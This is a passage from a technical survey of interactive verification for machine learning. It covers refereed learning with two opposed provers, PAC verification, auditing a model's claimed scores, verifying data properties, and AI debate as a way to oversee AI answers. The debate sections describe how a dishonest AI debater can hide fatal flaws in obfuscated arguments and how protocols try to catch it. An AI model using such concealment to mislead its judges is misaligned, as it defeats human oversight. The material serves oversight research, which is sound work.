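The provers can avoid most of this work by tabulating each model separately. Once they fix the bits that both models use, the two models depend on separate sets of bits, so their outputs are independent. If h₀ then outputs 1 on a quarter of its remaining settings and h₁ on half of its own, the models differ on 1/4 · 1/2 + 3/4 · 1/2 = 1/2 of the inputs. Two tables with 2^j entries each therefore replace one table with 2^(2j). The provers can't fill in these tables with far fewer than 2^j queries, since *Quantum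 Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) gives a lower bound on the order of 2^j even for learning a single junta approximately.

| Relevant bits per model (j) | Queries by a learner alone, at least | Settings in the provers' joint table | Entries in two separate tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 340 | about 1 million | about 2,000 |
| 20 | about 350,000 | about 1.1 trillion | about 2 million |
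| 30 | about 360 million | about 10^18 | about 2 billion |

With separate tables and j = 30, each prover does somewhat more work than the learner would have done alone, but a large computer can do it, and the learner avoids hundreds of millions of queries.

The learner doesn't have to know in advance which bits affect the model's answers. For each relevant bit, the provers send two inputs that differ only in that bit but get different answers from the model, and the learner checks this with two queries. A dishonest prover can't pass off an irrelevant bit as relevant, because flipping it never changes the answer, and the honest prover makes sure that no relevant bit is missing.

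### What this means for neural networks

The junta protocol is impractical for most neural networks. An image classifier or a protein model typically depends on nearly all of its input, so j is close to d, and building a table with 2^j entries is as infeasible as searching through every input.

The hardness result does carry over, because a very simple network can compute any 3-SAT formula. It has one hidden unit per clause, which switches on if at least one term in the clause is true, and an output unit that switches on if all the hidden units are on. So unless 3-SAT has an efficient algorithm, no protocol with a purely multiplicative guarantee can be efficient for every pair of networks, even if the networks are this small and everyone can see their weights.

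That is a worst-case statement. Developers don't train networks to encode hard formulas, and the ones they train might have some structure that makes disagreements easier to count. Decision trees, like juntas, have such a structure. Each leaf of a tree covers the inputs on which certain bits have certain values. A prover can compare two trees by going through every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and adding up the number of inputs they share whenever their answers differ. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have only a million pairs, even if the trees use all 1,000 input bits between them. It is an open question whether trained neural networks allow any comparable shortcut.

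Certifiable sum requires an honest prover to have the exact total. If the total is off by even one, a dishonest challenger that knows the true counts can get it rejected, so a prover can't just run two networks on a million random inputs and estimate how often they disagree. For two large networks, the practical choice at present is to accept an additive error as well, because the provers then only have to label inputs.

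## Which properties can be verified, with one prover and with two

A learner that accepts an additive error can also learn from a single prover, even one that may lie. Goldwasser and colleagues studied this setting under the name PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard for learning algorithms that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An algorithm meets it if, with high probability, it returns a model nearly as good as the best one in some class, such as all decision trees of a given size.

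In PAC verification, the learner questions one prover and then either returns a model or rejects. If the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − β the learner must return a model whose loss is at most η above that of the best model in the class. If the prover is dishonest, the learner may reject, but the probability that it returns a model outside this bound must still be at most β. A dishonest prover can therefore always prevent the learner from getting a model, for example by refusing to answer. In refereed learning, a dishonest prover can't do this because the honest prover ensures that the learner gets a result.

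The hard part is finding out how good the best model in the class is. The learner can estimate any one model's loss from a modest number of labels. But if a proposed model has a loss of 15%, it may be the best in the class, or another model may have a loss of 2%.

### Labels the prover cannot recognise

Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest protocol suits cases where inputs are cheap but labels are expensive, and where the prover can query the ground truth. It works as follows:

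1. The learner obtains k labelled samples and draws a much larger number of unlabelled ones.
2. It shuffles all the inputs together and sends them to the prover without any labels.
3. The prover labels every input.
4. The learner compares the prover's labels with the k labels it already has, and rejects if any differ. Otherwise it picks the model in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the prover's labels.

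The prover doesn't know which inputs the learner can check, so if more than a fraction η/4 of its labels are false, the chance that all k checks miss them is less than e^(−ηk/4). Setting k to (4/η)·ln(2/β) makes this at most β/2. A prover with fewer false labels may go undetected, but those labels change each model's measured loss by at most η/4, which the guarantee allows for.

With η = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the learner needs about 1,500 labels of its own to choose between two models, and the prover supplies about 400,000. The learner's number grows as 1/η and the prover's as 1/η². For larger classes, the prover's number also grows with the VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the models in the class can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. The learner's 1,500 labels are enough however large v is.

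The saving can disappear if the samples themselves are hard to obtain. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every model answers 0 on exactly half of the inputs, and they let the true answer be 1 everywhere, so the learner already knows every label. The best model is the one whose zeros fall on the least likely inputs, so the learner must find out which inputs are likely. If it must return a model from the class, it needs about v samples whatever the prover does, as many as it would need without a prover, up to a logarithmic factor.

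For other classes, a prover helps by showing that no model in the class can do well. One such class contains the models that answer 0 below some cut-off and 1 above it. The prover points to a region where the true answer is 1 and a second region further up where the true answer is 0, each with a weight of 10%. A cut-off low enough to get any of the first region right gets all of the second wrong, and any higher cut-off gets all of the first wrong, so every model in the class has a loss of at least 10%. The learner only has to check the two weights. For a class made of v such cut-offs side by side, Goldwasser and colleagues' learner needs about √v samples, while learning takes about v. But its guarantee is weaker, because the model it returns may have up to twice the best loss, plus η.

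Mutreja and Shafer proved that some classes require on the order of √v/η² samples even with a prover's help. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) builds on this lower bound and concludes that, for these classes, a learner that can ask only for approximate averages, not individual samples, needs a number of questions exponential in √v.

Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, extended PAC verification to more classes. For models that depend on only j input bits, with all inputs equally likely, their learner needs about 2^j random labelled samples, no matter how many bits the inputs have. They also found that the setting is trivial if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, because a constant number of labelled samples is then enough for any class, so the interesting protocols are those in which the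 honest prover is also efficient.

### Why one prover cannot give a purely multiplicative error

A small change to Canetti and colleagues' example with two hidden inputs shows what a single prover can't do. Suppose the true answer is 0 on every input and all inputs are equally likely. Model h₀ wrongly answers 1 on one input, and h₁ is always right. An honest prover has to convince the learner to choose h₁.

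Suppose h₁ is now changed so that it answers 1 on two other inputs, picked at random. Its loss is then twice that of h₀, so a learner with a multiplicative error below 2 must not choose it. But a dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did before the change. The learner will notice a difference only if it queries h₁ on one of the two inputs, and with q queries the chance of this is at most about 2q/2^d. The learner chose h₁ at least 95% of the time before the change and may choose it at most 5% of the time after, so it must query about 45% of all inputs, which is about 500 billion when d is 40.

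With a second, honest prover, the learner could use certifiable sum to find out that the models now differ on three inputs, and could compare them on those inputs.

Canetti and colleagues write that a learner with one prover would have to access the ground truth at almost every input. In this example, however, it's the models that the learner has to query. If the learner could run them without limit, it could find every input where they disagree by itself, and would then need only on the order of 1/ε² true answers.

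### Proving an average score to an auditor

Often the model already exists, and its owner wants to prove how well it performs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers an owner who claims, for example, that 20% of a chatbot's answers contain an error. A fixed rule scores each answer 0 or 1, so the claim is about the average score. An auditor who doesn't trust the owner wants to check the claim by scoring as few answers as possible.

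The auditor must accept claims that are nearly right and reject claims that are clearly wrong. For example, it might have to accept if the true average is within 1 percentage point of the claim and reject if it is more than 3 points away, with either decision allowed in between. The tolerance gap g is the distance between the two limits, here 0.02. The owner needs this leeway too, because it knows the average only from a sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that for averages well away from 0 and 1, an honest owner can be certain of passing only if the two parties together score a constant fraction of all possible inputs.

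In the simplest protocol, the auditor draws a random list of inputs and the owner returns a score for each. The auditor checks that the average score is close enough to the claim, then scores a random sample of the inputs itself. If the claim is badly wrong and the list is typical, more than a share g/4 of the owner's scores must be false for the average to pass. With g = 0.02 and a 5% chance of error, the owner scores about 88,000 inputs and the auditor about 740. An auditor working alone would need to score about 18,000, so the protocol increases the total work but shifts almost all of it to the owner.

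Couteau and colleagues' main protocol also shortens the owner's messages. The owner sends only the total score, and the auditor checks it by repeatedly halving the list, much as in certifiable sum. With no opponent to point out the false half, the auditor follows a random path. If the claimed average for the list is off by 0.005, a random path ends in a contradiction with probability at least 0.5%, so the auditor needs about 740 paths to be fairly sure of finding one.

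The auditor can't do much better with one prover. Couteau and colleagues prove that in any such protocol, the auditor must score on the order of 1/g answers, and the auditor and prover together must score on the order of 1/g².

### Why the auditor still needs fresh samples

The auditor scores only 740 answers, but it has to collect all 88,000 inputs. If the inputs come from a real population, such as users' conversations with a chatbot, any protocol needs at least on the order of 1/g² of them, unless the average is close to 0 or 1.

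The proof uses a simple model that the auditor can score without help. Each input is a coin toss, and the score is 1 for heads. Suppose the coin comes up heads 54% of the time, but the owner claims 50% and behaves exactly as an honest owner with a fair coin would. The auditor can then rely only on their own tosses, and needs about 1,700 of them to tell the two coins apart with 95% confidence. A difference a tenth the size requires a hundred times as many tosses.

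A second prover would not help here, since only the tosses could show which prover's figure is right.

The exception near 0 and 1 covers claims that something never happens. For example, the owner might claim that its model never reveals a password. If the auditor must reject this claim when the true leak rate is above 1%, it can draw 300 inputs and accept if none leads to a leak. This takes on the order of 1/g samples and no help from the owner.

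The auditor also needs fewer samples if a public program generates the test inputs from random seeds. The owner can't lie about which input a seed produces, because the auditor can run the program itself, so the auditor only needs to generate the inputs it checks, about 1/g of them.

A generator lets many auditors share the owner's work. The parties fix the model, the generator and the scoring rules, then derive the seeds from a future lottery draw that none of them can influence. The owner scores the resulting public test set once, and any number of auditors can check the result, each scoring about 1/g answers. For 100 yes-or-no rules with g = 0.02, the owner needs about 180,000 inputs instead of 88,000, but each rule that relies on human judgment needs its own ratings.

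The resulting certificate covers only the generated inputs. If their distribution is within total variation distance τ of the real one, the real average can differ from the certified one by up to a further τ, and the protocol does not establish how large τ is. The possible error is largest for small groups. If τ is 0.01 and a group makes up 5% of the generated inputs, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows the group's real rate to differ from the certified one by up to 50 percentage points. The certificate also stops applying once the owner changes the model.

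### Fairness, calibration and other properties as averages

Many properties of a model are averages of this kind or comparisons between a few of them:

| Property | Averages to certify |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1: how often the model is wrong |
| Harmlessness | 1: how often a rater calls the answer harmful |
| Average robustness | 1: how often a random small change to the input changes the answer |
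| Calibration at one stated probability | 2 |
| Equal approval rates for two groups | 4 |
| Equal approval rates among qualified members of two groups | 4 |
| The same for both qualified and unqualified members | 8 |

A group's approval rate is the share of all inputs that belong to the group and get approved, divided by the share that belong to the group. Comparing two groups therefore takes four averages. Calibration means, for example, that it rains on 70% of the days for which a model gives a 70% chance of rain. To check this, the auditor takes the share of all days that had both a 70% forecast and rain, and compares it with 0.7 times the share that had a 70% forecast.

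This also works for ratings on a scale. If raters give up to five stars, the auditor can draw a random threshold from one to five for each answer and ask whether the rating reaches it. The share of answers whose ratings reach their thresholds is the average rating divided by five.

Auditing a small group takes more work. For a group that makes up 5% of the inputs, an error of 0.001 in the share of all inputs that are approved members of the group changes the group's approval rate by 2 percentage points. To certify the rate to within 2 points, the auditor needs a gap of about 0.001 instead of 0.02. The auditor then has to score 20 times as many answers, and the owner has to score 400 times as many. A generator that produces only members of the group avoids this extra work.

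### When owner and auditor score differently

Two people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so an honest owner's scores won't always match the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues allow the scores to differ by any amount on a share ρ of the inputs and by at most γ on the rest, so the average difference is at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

The auditor now tolerates some mismatches. If the owner's score for an answer is 0.8 and the auditor's is 0.7, the auditor records a mismatch with probability 0.1, by drawing a random threshold between 0 and 1 and checking whether the two scores fall on different sides of it. Apart from chance variation, an honest owner produces mismatches at a rate of at most κ, while a false claim produces them at a rate of at least g − κ. The auditor can distinguish the two if g is greater than 2κ.

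The owner has to score on the order of 1/(g − 2κ)² answers and the auditor g/(g − 2κ)², so both numbers rise quickly as κ approaches g/2. With g = 0.02, if raters disagree completely on 0.5% of answers and agree on the rest, both sides have to score four times as many answers as they would if the raters always agreed. If the raters disagree completely on 1%, the protocol no longer works.

Human raters often disagree far more than this. If the owner and the auditor each relied on one expert like those in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, κ would be about 0.29 and g would have to exceed 0.57, so the auditor could reject only claims that are very far from true. The parties also have to know a bound on κ beforehand, because the protocol doesn't check it.

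### What a second, opposed prover adds

Query delegation also works for average scores, as long as the score is deterministic. The learner draws about 18,000 inputs, as it would when working alone, and both provers score them. The learner needs no extra answers to make up for undetected lies, so each prover scores about 18,000 inputs, while a single owner would have to score 88,000.

| | Learner alone | One prover | Two opposed provers |
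|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the learner scores, for an average with gap g | about 1/g² | about 1/g | at most 1 |
| Fresh samples the learner needs | about 1/g² | about 1/g² | about 1/g² |
| Learner's queries for an exact average over 2^d inputs | about 2^d | about 2^d | at most 1 |
| Can a liar prevent a result? | – | yes | no |

The third row comes from certifiable sum, a protocol that Canetti and colleagues use to compare models. The protocol has other uses, and the ones described below are not from their paper, though each needs only a short argument.

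The learner can get the exact average of a score by certifying the sum of each input's score multiplied by its probability. The result has no tolerance gap and no failure probability. The learner must be able to query the score and the probability mass function, and the probabilities must have a limited number of binary digits. The honest prover must know the score of every input, which is conceivable if a program computes the score, as it could when measuring how often two versions of a model disagree. Finding a model's exact accuracy would usually take far too many experiments.

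Dividing one exact sum by another gives the exact rate within a group, and four sums give the exact gap between two groups, however small the groups are. Suppose a lender tests its model on synthetic loan applications of 100 bits each, all equally likely, and one in a million belongs to a certain minority. With one prover, comparing approval rates to within 2 percentage points would require the owner to score on the order of 10^15 applications, unless it had a generator for that minority. With two provers, the learner exchanges about 60 kilobytes of messages and gets the exact gap, provided the honest prover can count the approvals. If the comparison covers only applicants who would repay, the honest prover must also know who they are, which no program can compute.

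The same method gives the exact frequency of a rare failure, even one that affects a single input out of 2^100. Certifiable sample can then supply random examples of the failure for a person to inspect. The learner needs a rule for recognising failures.

### Claims that no bad input exists

A single prover can show that a model sometimes fails by naming an input on which it does, but it can't show that a black-box model never fails, because the learner would almost certainly miss one hidden failure.

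A learner with two opposed provers can determine whether or not a bad input exists with at most one check. The learner asks each prover for a bad input. If both name one, a bad input exists, since one of the provers is honest. If neither does, there is none. If only one of them names an input, the learner tests it. If the input is bad, the claim is refuted. If it isn't, the prover that named it is dishonest, so the other is honest and no bad input exists.

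This requires no probability distribution, only access to the model and a rule for judging one output. The learner could verify that no permitted change to an image alters a classifier's answer, a much stronger property than the average robustness in Couteau and colleagues' list. A counterexample would be a pair of images, and the learner would check the model's answers to both. The learner could also verify that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score.

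The largest error a model makes on any input is just as easy to verify. Each prover names an input and the error there, and the learner checks the larger claim. If the claim is true, that error is the maximum, because the honest prover has named the worst input. If it is false, the learner takes the other prover's figure.

Some claims combine "every" and "some". Suppose a company claims that for every customer request, at least one of its model's ten draft replies follows company policy. One prover disputes the claim by naming a request. The other picks one of the ten replies to that request, and the learner checks whether it follows the policy. The honest prover wins whether it disputes the claim or defends it, as in the board game that Feige and colleagues used.

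| Property | What the learner must be able to query | What the honest prover must know |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average score | the score and the probability mass function | the score of every input |
| Exact gap between two groups | the same, and which group an input belongs to | the score and group of every input |
| Exact frequency of a rare failure | a rule that recognises failures, and the probability mass function | every failure |
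| Largest error | the error on one input | the worst input |
| No bad input exists | a rule that recognises a bad input | one bad input, if there is any |
| Average that depends on experiments, with gap g | the ground truth, once | the truth for about 1/g² sampled inputs |

For the last row, the learner also needs samples from D.

The right-hand column shows where these protocols are hard to use. In practice, an honest company looking for bad inputs searches only a small part of the input space. If it finds nothing, the learner knows only that a sincere search failed, not that no bad input exists. A dishonest prover that wants the model to pass has no reason to mention a bad input it has found.

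### Properties of data

A buyer may want to verify something about a data set instead of a model. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on this, which Chiesa and Gur began and Herman and Rothblum developed. Suppose each record takes one of N possible values. A learner working alone needs roughly N samples to estimate how many of the values occur, how far the data are from evenly spread, or their entropy (a measure of how unpredictable a record is). With one untrusted prover that knows the distribution, roughly √N samples are enough. If N is a million, that is about 1,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

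Chiesa and Gur proved that it takes at least on the order of √N samples to verify that data are spread evenly over N possible values. To see why, suppose the data cover only a random half of the values, but the prover claims that they cover all of them evenly. Until a value repeats, the buyer's samples look just as they would if the claim were true, and the first repeat typically takes about √N draws.

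The opposite claim, that the data are far from evenly spread, is much easier to verify. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prover can convince the buyer of this using only a constant number of the buyer's samples, however large N is. A version of Marla's taste test shows how. The buyer tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a record from the data or a value picked at random from all N, each equally likely, and the prover has to say which it is. A prover that knows the data is right clearly more than half the time if they are far from evenly spread, but no prover can do better than guess if they are evenly spread.

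Canonne and colleagues also consider two sellers who want to prove to a buyer that their data sets differ, which would make both worth buying. Each seller knows only its own data, and the two cannot communicate. Unlike the competing provers in refereed learning, both sellers profit if the buyer is convinced, and both may be lying. The buyer again needs only a constant number of samples. A February 2026 revision adds protocols for showing that data do not fall into clusters and that they are far from having any property that is efficient to learn.

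If two provers both knew the whole distribution and one of them were honest, a constant number of samples would be enough for the buyer to check either kind of claim. The following argument is not taken from these papers. Each prover sends a list of all N probabilities. If the lists are more than τ apart in total variation distance, the buyer finds the set of values to which the first list gives more weight than the second. The two lists' totals for this set differ by more than τ, so the buyer draws samples, measures the fraction that fall in the set, and keeps the list whose total is closer to that fraction. With τ = 0.1, about 600 samples give 95% confidence for any N. The buyer then has a nearly correct description of the data and can compute from it any property that small changes in the probabilities barely affect. The lists must be short enough to send, so this works for a million values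 but not for 2^100.

### Properties that fit none of these forms

In all these protocols, the learner must be able to check a few individual outputs, samples or probabilities. If no such check is relevant to a property, adding provers won't help verify it.

A model's reasons are often of this kind. Two credit models might give the same answer to every possible application even though only one of them estimates each applicant's ethnicity as an intermediate step, so no query to their outputs can tell them apart. With access to the weights, the learner could check narrower claims, such as whether switching off a certain part of the network changes 3% of the answers. But someone would first have to decide which measurements count as evidence of a reason, and the protocols don't help with that.

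Behaviour on inputs that nobody can specify can't be verified either. An average score requires a probability distribution or at least samples from it, and nobody can sample the conversations that a chatbot will have next year. The claim that no bad input exists covers inputs nobody has thought of, but only if they fit a fixed format and the rule can determine whether they are bad. An AI agent that browses websites and runs programs is harder still to verify in this way, because its next input depends on how the world responds to its last action. Unless somebody can simulate those responses, the provers have no fixed function to answer questions about.

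## The same structure in AI debate

For many questions about an AI system's work, such as whether a business plan it wrote is any good, the only ground truth is a person's judgment, and the person may be unable to judge the whole answer at once. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate for this situation. Two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge, who only has to decide which of them won.

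### A game with a human judge

AI debate is a zero-sum game between two debaters. Each debater first states an answer to the question. The two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. All possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters choose their best statement at every turn, the end of that path shows who is right about the whole tree.

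Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues don't prove this and consider it an empirical question in each setting. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The same is true of the provers in refereed learning.

Irving and colleagues also tested a small version on handwritten digits. Two programs had the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, had only six pixels, three revealed by each program. One program named the true digit and the other a false one, and the judge chose between them. From six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits. With debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. Certifiable sum relies on the same kind of commitment, because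 the claimant has to state the totals of both halves before the challenger chooses one.

To find out how powerful debate could be in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an efficient program and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If only Alice speaks, she can present a solution for the judge to check, which covers the problems in NP. If Bob may reply, the answer to a question q is yes when

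∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where H is the judge's verdict. In words, Alice has a statement x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, that is, every problem solvable with polynomial memory. The board game with which Feige and colleagues reached PSPACE in 1988 has the same form.

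### Counting by debate

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to a large limit. There are 168 primes below 1,000, and 95 are below 500. If Alice claims there are 169, she must give a false count for the numbers below 500 or for the rest. Bob names the false half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds she is left with a false claim about one number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

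This is certifiable sum, with t(x) equal to 1 if x is prime and 0 otherwise, and Irving and colleagues described it seven years before Canetti and colleagues' paper. In both papers, each debate ends in one check. The main difference is that Irving and colleagues hold a single debate, so if Alice loses, the judge knows only that her count is false. Canetti and colleagues hold a second debate with the roles reversed, which gives the learner the correct total.

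The two settings compare as follows:

| | Refereed learning | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | a learner with few resources | a person, or a model trained to predict the person's verdicts |
| Oracle | the ground truth, for example a laboratory test | human judgment |
| What the provers claim | values of functions, sums over all inputs | that an answer or a proposed action is right |
| What the honest prover can compute | anything, in the general protocols | anything in the 2018 proposal, much less in later ones |
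| What the theory guarantees | a model whose loss is within a stated bound, if one prover is honest | a win for the debater who defends the right answer and plays well enough |
| When the parties run the protocol | whenever the learner wants a result | mainly during training |

The last row reflects a difference in purpose. Irving and colleagues want to train AI systems to give true answers. Once training succeeds, a user can accept the system's answer without holding a debate.

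Canetti and colleagues mention debate as a related field but call its methods and goals "very different from the ones here". They are right about the goals, since a debate produces a verdict on an answer, while refereed learning produces a bound on a model's loss.

The remark goes too far about the methods. The two fields share the halving search, and they also use a second prover for the same reason. In their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use competing debaters because single-prover proofs lose much of their power with a black box. The black box is human judgment in their work, and the models and the ground truth in refereed learning. Their formal definition is also close to the one Canetti and colleagues use, since it requires the honest debater to win with high probability whatever the opponent does. Refereed learning mostly adds certifiable sample, the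 bounds on loss, and the proofs about which kinds of access a learner needs.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half is false. In practice, he may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They solved several problems by changing the rules, but they had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate. A dishonest debater can often build such an argument.

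*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number N that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor N to say which one. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range without a factor, and even if he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones.

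Certifiable sum fails in the same way if the honest prover has limited computing power. Let t(x) be 1 if x divides N and 0 otherwise, and add up t(x) over the integers from 2 to the square root of N. Suppose the true sum is 1, but a dishonest claimant says it is 0. One division would expose the lie, but an honest challenger who can't factor N can't lead the learner to the divisor. Canetti and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the honest prover can compute every total.

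The judge can't simply believe Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her argument in steps that a person could check. Each step is easy to check on its own, so Bob can find a false one by going through them all. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

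Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two versions of debate for deterministic judgments. In one, Alice states what the computation's memory contains at the halfway point and Bob picks the half he disputes, as in refereed delegation. In the other, Alice writes down every step at once, Bob points to a step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This version uses cross-examination, which lets the parties question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. With a language model, this only requires asking a question without showing the model the earlier messages.

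If an AI system drafts a contract, the human rater reads only a small, fixed number of sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

When human judgment varies, the debaters also need random numbers that neither of them controls. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and, if the sum is 1 or more, subtract 1. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random. In certifiable sample, the learner draws the random number itself, so the provers don't need this step.

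The drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short enough for an AI system to follow but far too long when written out in steps for a person. If the length of the human version grows with the cube of the length of the AI version, 10,000 steps become a trillion. A programmer in such a debate would have to document code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. The method doesn't help the provers in refereed learning either, because the comparison of two models on 100-bit inputs has at least 2^100 steps when written out in full.

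### Probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path through the tree but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim. At the last level, the judge compares Bob's probability with a human judgment. Alice's reward increases with Bob's error, provided she named the right direction.

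Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each one a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten new subclaims at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

This makes things harder for an honest Alice. If her argument depends on many subclaims all being true, a dishonest Bob can defeat it by giving each a slightly low probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her to find a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most some small probability of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ times that amount. If Alice is right but has no stable argument, she loses. They regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the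 judge can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on which Alice he faces. The bound on his computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint was wrong because its definition of stability limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the answers to other subclaims. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, and the July 2026 version limits changes in each subclaim's own probability instead.

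### How sensitive an argument may be

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). It lets Bob choose a subclaim at random, without knowing which ones are false.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some question support her view, and she lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching a lie is at least 17/66, or about 26%. If there are very many papers and Alice lists two thirds of them, the minimum chance is (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

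If Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers, a single false entry could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it is 1 in 50. Li and colleagues let Bob reject such an argument as too sensitive. The debaters agree on a sensitivity limit beforehand, and Alice loses if her argument exceeds it.

The limit applies to a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. Call a set of Alice's answers critical if changing all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more so that every critical set has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight with which he can do this is ρ:

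| Alice's argument | Bob's weights | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, so most do | 1/17 for each of the 66 | about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, so most do | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 |
| All n subclaims are true, so the claim is true | 1 for each of the n | n |

Bob then picks each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a critical set, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their total weight is at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

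The debate continues with the subclaim Bob picked, which Alice has to support in the same way. After k levels, a person judges the last subclaim. The chance that Bob has picked a false subclaim at every level is at least 1/ρ^k, so he needs on the order of ρ^k debates to catch Alice reliably. With ρ = 4 and five levels, he catches a lie in at least one in 1,024 debates on average, and about 3,100 debates give him a 95% chance of catching one. Checking every subclaim would take far more work, since splitting each claim into 99 subclaims over five levels leads to about 9.5 billion final questions.

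Bob needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are wrong. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. If every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final questions are different, Bob and the judge together must ask at least (1 − 2β)·ρ^k questions to decide with failure probability β.

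### The sensitivity of a sum

Li and colleagues don't discuss certifiable sum, but their definition shows how much its challenger's knowledge helps. In each round, the claimant supports a total with the totals of two halves. Both halves must be right, so the last row of the table applies with n = 2, giving ρ = 2. With d-bit inputs there are d levels, so a challenger that can't compute the totals needs on the order of 2^d runs. This matches the 2^−d chance of reaching a single false value by choosing between halves with coin tosses.

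Splitting a total into two halves doesn't quite meet Li and colleagues' requirement that the true answers to the subclaims settle the original claim either way. Two false half-totals can add up to a true total if one is too high by as much as the other is too low. A claimant can only harm itself this way, because it turns a true claim into two false ones. If the total is false, at least one half must be false, so the calculation above still holds.

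The lower bound applies to the claim that two models agree on all inputs, which means the number of disagreements is zero. Counts can't be negative, so the total is zero exactly when both halves are zero, and the claim fits the definition. Under the bound, a challenger and a learner who can only query the models must compare them on at least 90% of all inputs to be right with probability 95%. This agrees with the earlier result that provers may have to search a constant share of all 2^d inputs.

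Comparing mistakes on a list of labelled inputs is much less sensitive, because it works like a majority vote. Suppose a dishonest prover labels a long list of inputs on which two yes-or-no models disagree, and claims that h₁ is wrong on two thirds of them, the share that corresponds to ε = 1. If h₁ is really wrong on at most half, at least a quarter of the claimed mistakes must be invented. An honest opponent that repeats the experiments for 11 randomly chosen claimed mistakes has about a 96% chance of finding an invented one, which the learner can confirm with one experiment.

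In query delegation, both provers label the whole list, but with spot checks the second prover would have to label it only after catching the first one lying.

### How little the judge has to read

When a judge has limited time, the amount it must read also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read from the debate and the input combined.

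Suppose a circuit with s logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a circuit with a million gates.

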